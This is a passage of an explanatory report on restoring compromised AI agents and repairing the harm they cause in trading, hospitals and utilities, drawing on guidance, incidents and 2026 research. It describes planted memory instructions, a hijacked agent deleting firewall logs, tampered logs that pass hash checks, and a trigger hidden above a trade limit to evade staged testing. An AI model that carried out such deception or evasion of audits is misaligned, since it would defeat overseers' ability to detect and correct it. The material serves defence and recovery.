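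If the drop reflects lost skill, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients, doctors would miss adenomas they would previously have found. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres' total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might explain the result. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the rate before anyone had it. That would be odd if doctors had only become worse at working alone.

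Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they may have become less attentive. The centres also never withdrew the software entirely, so the study can't show how doctors would perform after weeks without it, or whether they would recover.

Stopping the agent would be harder to justify if staff lost the skill to work without it. If working without the agent became twice as dangerous on the ward, c would rise from 0.02 to 0.04 patients, and the threshold from 5% to 10%. The ward would then be right to keep running some suspect agents that it would once have switched off.

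### Water and power: running equipment by hand

Manual operation can mean sending commands from the control room through the ordinary software, which takes little extra work. But if staff suspect that the network or controllers are also compromised, they may have to go to the equipment, as they did at 16 sites in Plymouth, Minnesota.

Suppose each of those 16 sites needs a visit every four hours, and a visit takes half an hour including the drive. One round takes eight hours of work, so two people have to be on the road at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week requires at least nine people working 40 hours each, and a small town may not have that many operators. The operators also need practice, because someone who has only watched a screen may not know which valve to open first, or how low the water in a tank can safely get before the pump has to start.

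Some functions can't pause while staff organise this. Sewage, for example, keeps arriving when its pumps are off. Engineers usually choose in advance a fail-safe state, which is what a device does when it loses its control signal. A gas valve can close. A chlorine pump has no such simple safe state, because stopping it lets germs through and leaving it at an attacker's setting puts too much chlorine in the water. A better fallback is an ordinary controller that delivers the normal dose, which the agent can't change.

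Grids have the same problem on a shorter timescale. If an agent matches generation to demand and staff freeze its last settings, the grid stays balanced only until demand changes. If demand rose by 10 MW a minute, generation would be 300 MW short after half an hour. Other generators would automatically make up some of the difference, but this would use up reserves the grid needs for breakdowns. Another controller therefore has to take over before staff shut the agent down. Rafy's grid check has a similar fallback for the commands it blocks.

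### What CISA and its partners advised

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is joint guidance published in December 2025 by nine agencies in seven countries. It covers language models, agents and other machine learning. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, because the models aren't reliable enough and sometimes invent facts.

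The agencies want operators to limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch, and their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace it.

Some of the advice would make a compromised agent easier to stop. Operators should negotiate the right to turn off AI features built into equipment. They should also send data out of the plant's network for the AI to analyse, instead of giving the AI permanent access to the network. If a compromised assistant can't access the network, operators can stop following its recommendations without changing anything in the plant.

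CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

Human involvement doesn't suit functions that need a response within seconds, such as balancing a grid after a power station fails. The agencies give slow response as one reason to limit AI control. In practice, their advice would leave the fastest functions to conventional automation, which they also recommend as the fallback. The guidance is voluntary and lets each operator set its own thresholds.

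### How fast each sector can stop, and for how long

The times below are rough estimates. They start when somebody decides to stop the agent and assume that the stop bypasses the model.

| | Time to stop | Usual fallback | How long the fallback lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, cash account | Seconds | Keep the shares | Indefinitely |
| Trading, borrowed money | Seconds for orders, hours or days for positions | People manage the positions | Until lenders demand cash the firm doesn't have |
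| Medicine | Seconds for the agent, hours to review its orders | Clinicians using ordinary software, or paper | Indefinitely with ordinary software, weeks on paper |
| Water | Minutes | Ordinary automation, or site visits | Indefinitely with automation, days or weeks by hand |
| Power | Seconds, if another controller is ready | Ordinary automation | Indefinitely with automation, perhaps minutes without it |

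The owner of a small cash account has the easiest decision, because doing nothing is a reasonable fallback. The shares may fall, but they might have fallen anyway. A hospital or a utility has to keep working, so how soon it can safely stop an agent depends on whether it has maintained its older way of working.

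## Restoring an agent that can be trusted again

Reinstalling the model after a compromise usually changes very little. Most of the attacks described so far left the model alone and changed something around it, such as the agent's notes, permissions or keys, a document it retrieves, or a tool's settings. If an attacker planted an instruction in the notes of a clinic's agent, a fresh copy of the model connected to those notes will read it again. The clinic also may not know when the attacker got in, in which case it can't tell which backups are unaffected.

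A cautious owner would restore the agent in eight steps:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials.
3. Isolate its memory.
4. Date the first corrupted entry.
5. Return to a copy from before that date.
6. Replay past inputs with clean data.
7. Compare the new decisions with the old ones.
8. Return authority in stages.

The order can change. If the agent is emptying an account, its owner should revoke the credentials first, even if that loses some evidence.

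### Evidence and credentials

Staff should copy the agent's memory, instructions, tool settings, permissions and logs before they repair anything, because repairs overwrite evidence. Some evidence may already be gone. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Staff therefore need records that the agent could not reach, such as the broker's list of trades.

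Replacing the agent's main key may not shut the attacker out. The attacker may have used it to create other keys or to give another account access, so staff have to find and cancel those too. They also need to store the new key somewhere safe, because if they save it on a computer the attacker still controls, they will soon have to replace it again.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

A log is tamper-evident if later changes to it show. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and it changes if the data change. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

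hash of entry 40 = H(entry 40, hash of entry 39)

An attacker who edits entry 40 of the log can hide the change by recomputing that entry's hash and every later one. To prevent this, the software can use a secret key in the calculation, or the owner can give the latest hash to an outside party, as the design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) allows. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check caught all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in a chain with a secret key.

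But a hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding agent's software so that it left the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain verified all 28 logs. Careful reading helped only a little in another test, where groups of three people flagged 37% of altered logs as altered, and also 10% of unaltered ones.

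A second record, kept outside the agent's software, worked much better. Dai and colleagues compared each log with their own ledger of the messages to and from the model. They found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 intact logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check this way.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway lists four. The fourth email shows that the log may be incomplete, though it doesn't show who sent it, because a person may have used the same account. Zhao also points out that one unapproved email proves that an agent broke a rule, while proving that it never did requires a record that would have captured every email. A clean log from the agent's own software is therefore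 not enough to clear the agent.

Brokers and pharmacies already keep their own records of many of an agent's actions. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that every service an agent contacts should sign a receipt, which the agent could neither forge nor leave out. This would work only for services that take part.

### Isolating memory and dating the first false entry

Isolating memory means keeping it for study while preventing any agent from reading it. Deleting only the false entry is not enough, because the agent may have used it to write summaries and other notes. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems after an entry was deleted, corrected or made obsolete, and found that between 70% and 94% of the affected items stayed in use.

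The MemoRepair system first withdraws everything derived from the bad entry and then rebuilds what it can. If the agent recorded the sources of every item, no affected item stays in use. But MemoRepair restored only 5% to 45% of the items it tried to save, depending on the test, so an agent repaired this way may have much less information than before.

Staff can easily find the first false entry if they know the planted text and can search for it. Otherwise, they may have only a harmful decision to start from. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method that ranks stored entries partly by how much they contributed to the harm. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adapted version removed only 31% of the false entries in a different set of cases.

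Staff can also test old copies of the memory to find the first corrupt one. Suppose they have 16 weekly copies and know that the newest is corrupt. They load the eighth and give the agent a task that reveals the fault. If the fault appears, they try an earlier copy, and if not, a later one. Four tests are enough. The method fails if the task doesn't trigger the planted instruction, because a corrupt copy will then pass. The attacker may also have had access for weeks before planting anything, so staff may need to restore permissions and tool settings from an earlier date than the memory.

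Even if a company knows when the first false entry was made, it may have no clean backup to restore. If it keeps backups for 30 days and the entry is 40 days old, every backup contains the entry, and the company has to repair the agent's current memory instead.

### Tracing what a false entry influenced

Wang and colleagues developed software that records which memories and observations the agent used for each claim, plan and action. It follows these links forward from entries known to be false, keeps conclusions that have independent support, and reruns the affected steps that led to the final answer.

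They tested the method on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The table shows how often each method corrected the answer and how often the answer was still correct when they asked again using the repaired memory. The third column combines two of their published rates.

| Method | Corrected at first | Still correct when asked again | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
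| Erase all memory | 41% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace, then rerun the affected steps | 85% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Trace, then rerun nearly everything | 84% | 78% | 24.0 |

Rerunning only the affected steps gives the best immediate result, but the third column matters more for a compromised agent. A hospital should probably pay for the extra model calls.

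The repeated failures occurred mostly in cases with out-of-date entries, so the gap may be smaller after an attack. In a second test with 50 cases of planted entries, the cheaper tracing method corrected 68%, and about 6% of those failed again. Both tests gave the software a list of the false entries, which a real owner would first have to find. The check for independent support is also lenient. If a travel plan sets a destination and a budget, one sound source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan.

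Asking the agent to clean its own memory is less dependable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted false entries in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, then told each agent to repair its memory. On average, the agents removed the false content in 86% of cases, kept all the required good entries in 63%, and did both in 56%. The best and worst combinations, at 93% and 21%, used the same memory system, so a good memory system doesn't guarantee a good repair.

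Knowing where each entry came from helps with removing planted ones. *memorywire* (2026) tested its own tool and reports that deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven methods. Doing nothing and erasing everything both score 0 on this scale. Deleting by source removed four of the five kinds of planted entry, but not falsehoods embedded in legitimate entries. Filters that looked for suspicious wording scored only 0.036.

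### Three false entries among 5,000

Suppose an agent's memory holds 5,000 entries, 3 of them false, and the oldest false one was written 40 days ago. The agent writes 50 entries a day, so it has added 2,000 since the attack began. It used the false entries in writing 60 later ones, of which 45 also have sound support and 15 do not.

| | Delete everything from the past 40 days | Trace the 3 false entries |
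|---|---|---|
| Entries removed | 2,000 | 18 |
| Sound entries lost | 1,982 | None |
| Entries to examine | None | 63 |
| If there is a fourth false entry, 20 days old | Removed | Probably missed |
| If there is a fourth false entry, 45 days old | Missed | Probably missed |
| If the agent's records of its sources are incomplete | No effect | Some of the 15 remain |

Tracing is far more precise, but it relies on the agent's records. If those records include 90% of the links, tracing will find about 90% of the entries written directly from a false one. It will find only about 81% of the entries one step further on, because both links must be recorded.

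Deleting by date can miss an old entry that the agent rewrote last week, because the entry may keep its original date. A copy of the whole memory from 41 days ago would not contain the rewrite.

The losses also matter more in some jobs than in others. A trading agent can get a record of its recent trades from the broker. A medical agent might lose last week's note about a patient's reaction to penicillin, which could be dangerous if nobody recorded the reaction elsewhere.

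A middle option is to isolate all 2,000 entries, then restore those that software can confirm from another source. If 1,600 match the broker's or hospital's own records, people need to check only the other 400. At a minute each, that takes about 7 hours, compared with 33 for all 2,000. The agent works without those 400 until the checks are finished.

### Replaying past inputs

Once the memory is clean, staff can rerun the requests the agent received during the attack and see what it decides now. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that deleting the planted entry and rerunning the agent corrected more than 90% of the corrupted answers for three levels of attack. The replay has to run without access to real accounts or equipment, or the agent may place the same orders twice. Staff also have to replace any false documents, since the original requests may lead the agent back to them.

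Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some decisions will change in a replay even without an attack. Suppose a clean agent, given the same 1,000 requests twice, changes its decision on 30. If the replay differs from the attack period on 70, about 40 of the differences are probably due to the attack. Staff can't tell which 40 from the count, so they have to examine all 70. They can also use the list of differences to decide where to start repairing the harm. But matching decisions don't prove that the agent is clean, because a planted instruction may be triggered only by a request that wasn't in the replay.

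### What a rollback cannot reach

Returning to an earlier copy changes only what the agent's owner controls. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action already has the right to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

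An email containing patient records fails the third condition as soon as it reaches an outsider, even if the sender can delete it. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. They placed 203 outside the most harmless class, including 115 in the class for actions that are hardest to undo. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance. When one of the two reviewed a sample with AI help, he agreed exactly with only half of the ratings, and he usually chose a stricter class when he disagreed.

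In tests, restoring a file to an earlier version also erased changes that someone else had made since. Merging the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes. A hospital that restored Monday's version of a patient's record could likewise erase an allergy that a nurse correctly added on Tuesday.

Some designs go beyond restoring files and reverse the agent's actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) keeps a log of actions and undoes them in reverse order. If an agent opened an account and then moved money into it, for example, the money has to come back before the account closes. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance. Neither approach helps if no compensating action exists, and a false log could make the software undo the wrong actions.

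A restored agent may also repeat actions that it no longer remembers. An agent restored to last week's memory could pay an invoice again because it has no record of paying it on Friday. Lobstar Wilde gave away its coins after a similar loss of memory. The owner should therefore update the agent from the bank's or broker's records before letting it act again.

An organisation also can't repair other organisations' agents itself. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls apply. If a hospital's agent has passed a false entry to a pharmacy's agent, the hospital can ask the pharmacy to remove the entry but can't remove it itself.

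### What to show before the agent returns

The tests below are inferred from the failures described earlier, and the sample sizes are illustrative.

Operators can test a restored trading agent by replaying past markets. Software feeds it the prices and news of an earlier day in sequence, without revealing what came next, and sends its orders to a simulator. The days should include calm ones, crashes and the days of the attack. They should also be more recent than the model's training data, because a model may recognise a famous event, as Google's apparently did with the false AP tweet. The agent passes if it stays within its limits and decides much as it did before the attack. Profit is a poor test, since small, steady losses can look like bad luck for years. Past prices don't react to the agent's orders, so a replay gives little evidence of what a large sale would do to the market.

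A medical agent needs clinical revalidation, in which clinicians judge its advice again. Comparing its advice with past decisions is not enough, because some of those decisions may have been wrong. If the normal rate of serious errors is 2%, clinicians need to review about 1,600 cases to show that the agent's rate is below 3%, with the same 5% and 80% chances as in the earlier calculation. They can use old cases, so the review puts no patient at risk.

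They should also test the agent on the subject of the attack. After the enoxaparin attack, for example, they could invent 60 patients with clots and failing kidneys. If the agent recommends the right dose for all 60, its true failure rate on such patients is probably below 5%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take about 300 patients without an error. The tests should also cover other drugs that the kidneys clear, since the attacker may have changed more than one guideline.

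A utility has to check the equipment as well as the agent, because the agent may have changed a controller that would keep running with those changes after the agent is disconnected. Engineers schedule an outage for one pump or line while others carry the load, and compare the controller's program and every setting with a copy stored offline. Then they test the protection, for instance by lowering a float switch by hand to see whether the pump starts, or feeding a test current into a relay to see whether it opens the breaker.

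Before a utility reconnects an agent to its equipment, engineers should compare the program on each controller with a copy kept offline. They should read the controllers with a computer that was never connected to the suspect network, because malware can hide its changes from the software engineers normally use, as Stuxnet did. The offline copy may also be unreliable if it predates a legitimate change or was made after the attacker altered the program. The utility may have to wait months for a season when it can spare the equipment for this check, and it should keep the agent disconnected until then.

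### Returning authority in stages

An agent that passes these tests can start by giving advice that nobody acts on, so that staff can compare it with human decisions. Next it can act with approval, and later within tight limits. Staff should set the condition for each stage in advance and count decisions instead of days, because a quiet month may test very little. If people carefully check 300 decisions and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%, which is low enough for $50 trades but perhaps not for drug orders.

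An attacker could plant an instruction designed to survive this process. If it applies only to orders above $10,000, an agent limited to $500 will pass every early stage. Staff should also test the agent with its full former authority in a simulator before they return any of that authority. They may decide to keep the lower limit permanently, particularly if they never found out how the attacker got in.

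## Repairing the harm: trades, patients and equipment

Some of the damage a compromised agent does is reversible, and money can make up for some of the rest.

| | Reversible | Only money can make up for it | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Unfilled orders, a few trades at absurd prices | Losses on trades that stand | A firm's bankruptcy |
| Medicine | Orders that nobody has carried out, false entries in records | Extra treatment, lost earnings | Death, lasting injury |
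| Water and power | Changed settings, stopped pumps, open breakers | Wrecked equipment, spoiled goods | Injuries from bad water or a blackout |

### Cancelling a trade

An exchange can cancel a trade, but only in narrow circumstances. Nasdaq (2022) defines a trade as "clearly erroneous" if there is an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the stock. Only a member of the exchange, usually a broker, can ask for a review, and must do so within 30 minutes of the trade. A customer therefore has to persuade the broker to ask. Nasdaq generally decides within another 30 minutes, and at the latest before the market opens on the next trading day.

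The price must also differ enough from a reference price, normally the last sale before the disputed trade.

| Reference price | Minimum difference in market hours | Minimum difference before the opening or after the close |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| $25 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |

The middle column now applies to very few trades. Most American stocks come under the Limit Up-Limit Down rule, which prevents trades too far from the recent average price. Under changes it proposed in 2022, Nasdaq reviews trades in these stocks during market hours only in special cases, such as when the price limits were unavailable or an exchange fault let a trade through outside them. The reason is that the limits offer similar protection, according to a regulatory notice on the legal site Justia (2022). Trading firms had also asked for more certainty that trades inside the limits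 would stand, according to a filing by the exchange operator MIAX (2022).

Suppose a hijacked agent buys a large company's stock that has averaged $60 over the past five minutes, which sets the limits at $57 and $63. If the agent pays $62.90 at noon, the trade stands, even though the price is almost 5% too high. If it pays $64 before the market opens and the last sale was at $60, the difference is 6.7% and the broker can ask for a review.

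The deadline rules out more trades. In an earlier example, an agent lost $200 a minute for 40 minutes before its owner cut it off. If the broker complains then, the trades from the first ten minutes are too old. The trades behind the other $6,000 of losses meet the deadline, but Nasdaq will not cancel any of them if they were all at normal market prices.

Many retail orders never reach an exchange, because another firm fills them directly. FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, covers these trades in *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, with the same thresholds as Nasdaq. Its officers normally review trades on their own initiative. A broker can also request a review if its own technical fault caused a trade outside the price limits, but it must certify that the fault was genuine. A customer's hijacked agent is unlikely to count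 as the broker's technical fault.

These rules are hard on the victim, but there is a good argument for them. Cancelling a sale would pass the loss to whoever sold to the agent, who did nothing wrong and may already have spent the money on other shares. After Knight Capital's failure in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled only trades at least 30% away from the opening price, so most trades stood. Nasdaq uses the same 30% threshold when an event affects 20 or more stocks within five minutes.

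### Settlement and selling back

American share trades settle on the next business day, when the shares and the cash change hands. Settlement took two days until May 2024. A trade is binding from the moment it happens, and a clearing house guarantees it. But FINRA can cancel several days' trades together if they all relied on the same badly mistaken information about a new or changed security, as long as the trades haven't settled.

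The settlement delay is more useful against theft. Brokers commonly let customers withdraw the proceeds of a sale only after it settles. An attacker who makes an agent sell $10,000 of shares on Monday may have to wait until Tuesday to withdraw the cash, which gives the owner or the broker time to lock the account.

The practical remedy for most bad trades is to make the opposite trade. If the agent bought $10,000 of a stock that has since fallen 5%, the owner can sell it for $9,500, which turns the position back into cash and keeps the loss from growing beyond $500. If the agent sold something the owner wanted to keep, the owner can buy it back but may still owe tax on the original sale.

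### Why nobody can cancel a confirmed crypto transfer

A blockchain is a shared ledger, copied across many computers, with no exchange official who can cancel an entry. The computers check that the sender's secret key signed the transfer and that the sender has the funds, but they can't check who used the key or why. They build later entries on top of a confirmed transfer, so removing it would mean rewriting those too. On a large network, that would require control of most of the computing power or money that secures it, or an agreement among its users. In 2016, many Ethereum users agreed to undo a theft, but others refused and kept the old ledger going as a separate currency.

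That leaves three realistic ways to get the coins back. The thief can return them, as happened with most of the money in the first theft at Bankr. A company that controls the coins can freeze them. Or the police can seize them, which usually requires the thief's key.

In August 2021 a thief took about $610 million from Poly Network, a service that moved coins between blockchains. Tether, which issues a digital dollar and can block any address from spending it, froze about $33 million. The thief returned nearly all the rest within about two weeks, apparently by choice. Seizure can take much longer. Hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and American authorities seized about 94,000 of them five and a half years later, in February 2022.

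The issuer of a digital dollar can freeze stolen coins. Nobody can freeze bitcoin itself, but an exchange can lock the account of a customer who deposits stolen bitcoin. A thief who knows this will quickly swap digital dollars for something else, so the owner of a hijacked crypto agent should contact the issuer and the large exchanges within minutes.

### Who bears the loss

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers American brokerage customers for up to $500,000 each, including up to $250,000 in cash, but only when a brokerage firm fails and customers' assets are missing. A rogue agent alone doesn't trigger this coverage, though customers may assume it does. SIPC also doesn't cover a fall in the value of shares, losses from bad advice, or most crypto.

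An agent's bad trade reduces an account's value, but no assets are missing, so SIPC pays nothing. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* says that the protection may apply if someone fraudulently transfers securities out of an account, though here too the broker must have failed. *Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC)*, a page on the US government's site for investors, describes unauthorised trades as one of the hardest issues in these cases. The customer has to show that the trade was unauthorised, which may be difficult for somebody who lets an agent trade overnight.

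Brokers' terms put the loss on the customer. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states, "You assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". Finder, a financial comparison site, read the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The platforms differ in how much a customer can lose. Coinbase offers an isolated sub-account with caps on capital and trade size, while Webull's disclosures describe a direct connection to the customer's main account.

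Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing its in-app agent before release, states that disabling the agent doesn't cancel or unwind orders Robinhood has already received. The terms for ordinary customers may differ.

*Agents at the Gate* (2026), an article by lawyers on LexBlog, argues that a broker's disclaimers leave several questions open, including whether an agent that picks trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice and, if so, who legally counts as the adviser. The developer that built the agent, the platform that connected it and the user who authorised it could each blame the others. The article predicts years of litigation unless Congress acts.

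The dispute is harder to settle if the agent was compromised than if it made an ordinary mistake. The customer can correctly argue that an attacker gave the order, and the broker can correctly answer that the order carried valid credentials, which the customer had chosen to give to an agent that reads web pages written by strangers. If the attacker got in through a flaw in the developer's software, it seems fairest for the developer to pay, but its terms may exclude this liability too.

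Records would matter a great deal in such a case. Robinhood (2026) says its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did, and help resolve disputes. If the customer asked for $100 of a stock and the agent bought $10,000 of it, that comparison would be strong evidence. But Robinhood doesn't promise a refund, and the customer's conversation with an outside agent may be stored on another company's computers.

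A compromised trading agent may harm other traders as well as its owner. An attacker could use several agents to place orders that the attacker intends to cancel, which misleads other traders about demand. American law calls this spoofing, and the offence requires intent. The owner of a hijacked agent had no such intent, and according to LexBlog it is unclear whether a model can have intent at all. If the attacker is never caught, the traders who lost money may have nobody to claim from.

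### Finding the patients

After a clinical agent has given corrupted advice, the hospital has to search past cases to find out who received it, which is called a look-back. Suppose the false guideline on enoxaparin was in the library for eight weeks.

1. Staff define who was at risk, here anyone with failing kidneys who received the full dose after the guideline changed.
2. They search the drug orders and kidney results for those patients.
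3. They contact the ones still taking the drug first, because their harm is still preventable.
4. A doctor examines each patient for signs of harm and changes the treatment.
5. Staff correct the record and tell the patient what happened.

The search should start from the orders rather than the assistant's log. A doctor who learned the false rule from the assistant in the first week may have applied it from memory for the next seven weeks, and the log would show only the first patient.

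At the earlier rate of two such patients a week, the attack affected 16 patients. On average, 1.6 of them would have had a serious bleed at the normal 10% risk, and 6.4 at the 40% risk from the full dose. So about three quarters of the bleeds are due to the false dose, but no examination can show which ones. A hospital that compensates only patients who can prove the cause may pay nobody. Compensating everyone who bled seems better, even though the hospital will then pay for about one or two bleeds that would have happened anyway.

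The sooner doctors find each patient, the more they can do. The drug protamine partly reverses the blood thinner enoxaparin if a doctor gives it soon enough, but it can't repair the damage from a brain bleed that happened a month earlier.

Attackers caused none of the look-backs below, but each shows a different difficulty.

In 2016, Britain's medicines regulator warned family doctors about a calculator in SystmOne, a widely used patient-record program. The calculator estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, which helps doctors decide whom to offer statins, and some of its results might have been wrong since 2009. Practices had to recalculate affected patients' scores. Some patients may have taken statins for years unnecessarily or gone without statins they needed, though the regulator thought the risk to patients was low. Of the three cases, this one is the closest to a compromised clinical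 agent, because the software gave plausible wrong advice and a doctor made each decision.

A laboratory in Newfoundland, Canada, made errors between 1997 and 2005 in testing whether breast cancers would respond to hormone treatment. Retests of about 1,000 patients' samples changed the result for nearly 400, some of whom had missed a treatment that might have helped them. Retesting was possible because the hospital had kept the tissue. If an agent altered a diagnosis that was based on a conversation, there would be no similar sample to retest. The health authority told patients slowly and incompletely, and a public inquiry reported only in 2009.

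The third case shows that a look-back only a few weeks later can still be too late. In September and October 2021, a private laboratory in Wolverhampton, England, reported about 39,000 positive Covid-19 tests as negative. Officials asked people who might still be infectious to take another test, but many of the others had already gone back to work and infected someone. Britain's public health agency later estimated that the errors led to just over 20 extra deaths. The estimate is based on statistics for the area, so nobody can identify the people who died.

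### Correcting records and telling patients

When a patient's record contains a false entry, staff usually mark it as wrong, add the correct information and keep the original visible to anyone who checks. They shouldn't delete the entry, because a doctor who relied on it to treat the patient may need to show later what the record contained at the time. An AI system that reads the record should get only the corrected version, or it may repeat the error.

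Copies of the false entry are harder to correct. If the entry went into a discharge letter, the family doctor has it too, and perhaps a pharmacy and an insurer. In the earlier example of copied notes, one planted line had become 3.4 lines by Friday. The hospital can search its own notes for that line, but it has to ask everyone else to correct their records, and should ask them to confirm that they have.

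Hospitals in England have a legal duty to tell patients about serious safety incidents and to apologise. Telling patients is also useful, because someone who knows about a wrong dose can report a symptom that the look-back missed. But if a hospital warns all 5,000 people who might have received bad advice when only 16 were at real risk, many of the rest may worry, and some may stop taking a drug they need. A letter to the 16 and a public statement for everyone else is probably better, provided the hospital is confident that its search found everyone at risk.

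### What the Synnovis attack did to patients

Most of what we know about recovery from cyber attacks in medicine comes from attacks that disrupted services. On 3 June 2024, a criminal group called Qilin locked the computers of Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London, and demanded a ransom. Hospitals then had to wait longer than normal for blood tests.

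In the second week after the cyber attack on Synnovis, the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 1,294 outpatient appointments and 320 procedures, including 111 cancer treatments, and 46 organs went to other trusts, according to Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024). NHS England reported that in the eighth week the trusts still postponed 1,074 appointments but only 52 procedures. Synnovis was then rebuilding more than 60 laboratory systems. By 15 August, according to NHS England, it had rebuilt its core systems and was starting to take back tests for family doctors.

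In the sixteenth week after the cyber attack on London hospitals, the two trusts postponed six appointments and five procedures. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) gives provisional totals of 10,152 appointments and 1,710 procedures postponed by then. Blood transfusion systems were still down, and Healthcare Management's *Most services back on track after cyber attack on London hospitals* lists them among the last to return. Doctors who couldn't match blood quickly had used blood that suits almost anyone, which ran down stocks across England.

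It took longer still to count the harm.

| Count | Incidents | Low or minor harm | Moderate harm | Severe or major harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 498 | 114 | 5 | None reported |
| January 2025 | Not given | More than 120 | 11 | 2 |
| About June 2025 | Nearly 600 | 155 | 14 | 1 |

The first row comes from Digital Health's *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of ‘moderate’ patient harm* (2024), published when 91 events were still under review. The second comes from health service data obtained by Bloomberg and reported in Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (2025). In that data, "major" meant a long-term or permanent effect, or a shorter life. The third comes from Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack*. The counts may cover slightly different areas or use different categories, which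 could explain why the most serious cases fell from two to one.

One patient died, and King's College Hospital needed a detailed investigation to establish that the attack had contributed. The hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several contributing factors, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*. *Ransomware*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that proving an attack caused a death is much more contentious than claiming that such attacks harm patients in general.

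The attackers also published stolen patient data, and work to identify the affected patients is still going on. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* explains that Synnovis needed more than a year to work out whose data it was because the files were fragmented and incomplete. Two years after the attack, a hospital trust in Essex was still trying to identify the patients behind about 2,380 records so that it could tell them, according to Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*.

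### Change Healthcare, and why lost service is easier to repair

Change Healthcare handles insurance claims and prescriptions for a large share of American patients. A ransomware attack in February 2024 forced it to disconnect its systems. Pharmacies couldn't check what a patient's insurance would pay, so some patients had to pay the full price or leave without their drugs. Most pharmacy claims were going through again within about two weeks, but the company didn't declare its main claims service fully restored until November. Its owner, UnitedHealth, lent hospitals and doctors about $9 billion to keep them operating.

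In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in approval for treatment. There appears to be no national count of cancelled treatments or injured patients like the one for Synnovis, perhaps because thousands of separate organisations would have had to contribute.

If a compromised clinical agent gave corrupted advice, the service would appear to work throughout, and there would be no list of affected patients. At King's, everyone knew on the first day that the laboratory was down, and the hospital had a list of every appointment it postponed. Most of the new harm there stopped when the tests came back, but fixing an agent wouldn't help anyone it had already misled. The search for affected patients could begin only once somebody had discovered the attack. Sixteen weeks is therefore a poor estimate of how long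 recovery from a corrupted agent would take. The search for the owners of the stolen records may be a better guide, since it also meant working backwards from damaged information to individual people.

A loss of service can also leave errors in patient records. In August 2022 an attack cut off CareNotes, a patient-record system, at a dozen British health trusts, and it took months to put everything right, according to The Doctor's *Cybersecurity*. Staff who have worked on paper for weeks must later enter their notes into the system, and an agent that reads a record before they finish will base its advice on outdated information about the patient.

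### Flushing and sampling water

If a compromised agent has put too much of a chemical into a town's water, operators correct the dose, isolate the affected tanks and pipes, and flush them by opening hydrants so that clean water pushes the contaminated water out. A pipe 10 km long and 200 mm across holds 314 cubic metres. At 60 cubic metres an hour, replacing that water once takes just over five hours. Some of the old water mixes with the new or stays in side pipes, so crews may flush three times the volume, which takes about 16 hours. Then they sample the water at several places.

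Testing for germs adds at least a day. If the utility wants two clean sets of samples taken a day apart, the second result arrives two days after the flushing ends. Residents can boil their water in the meantime. Boiling doesn't remove most chemicals and may concentrate them as the water evaporates, so for chemical contamination the utility has to supply other drinking water.

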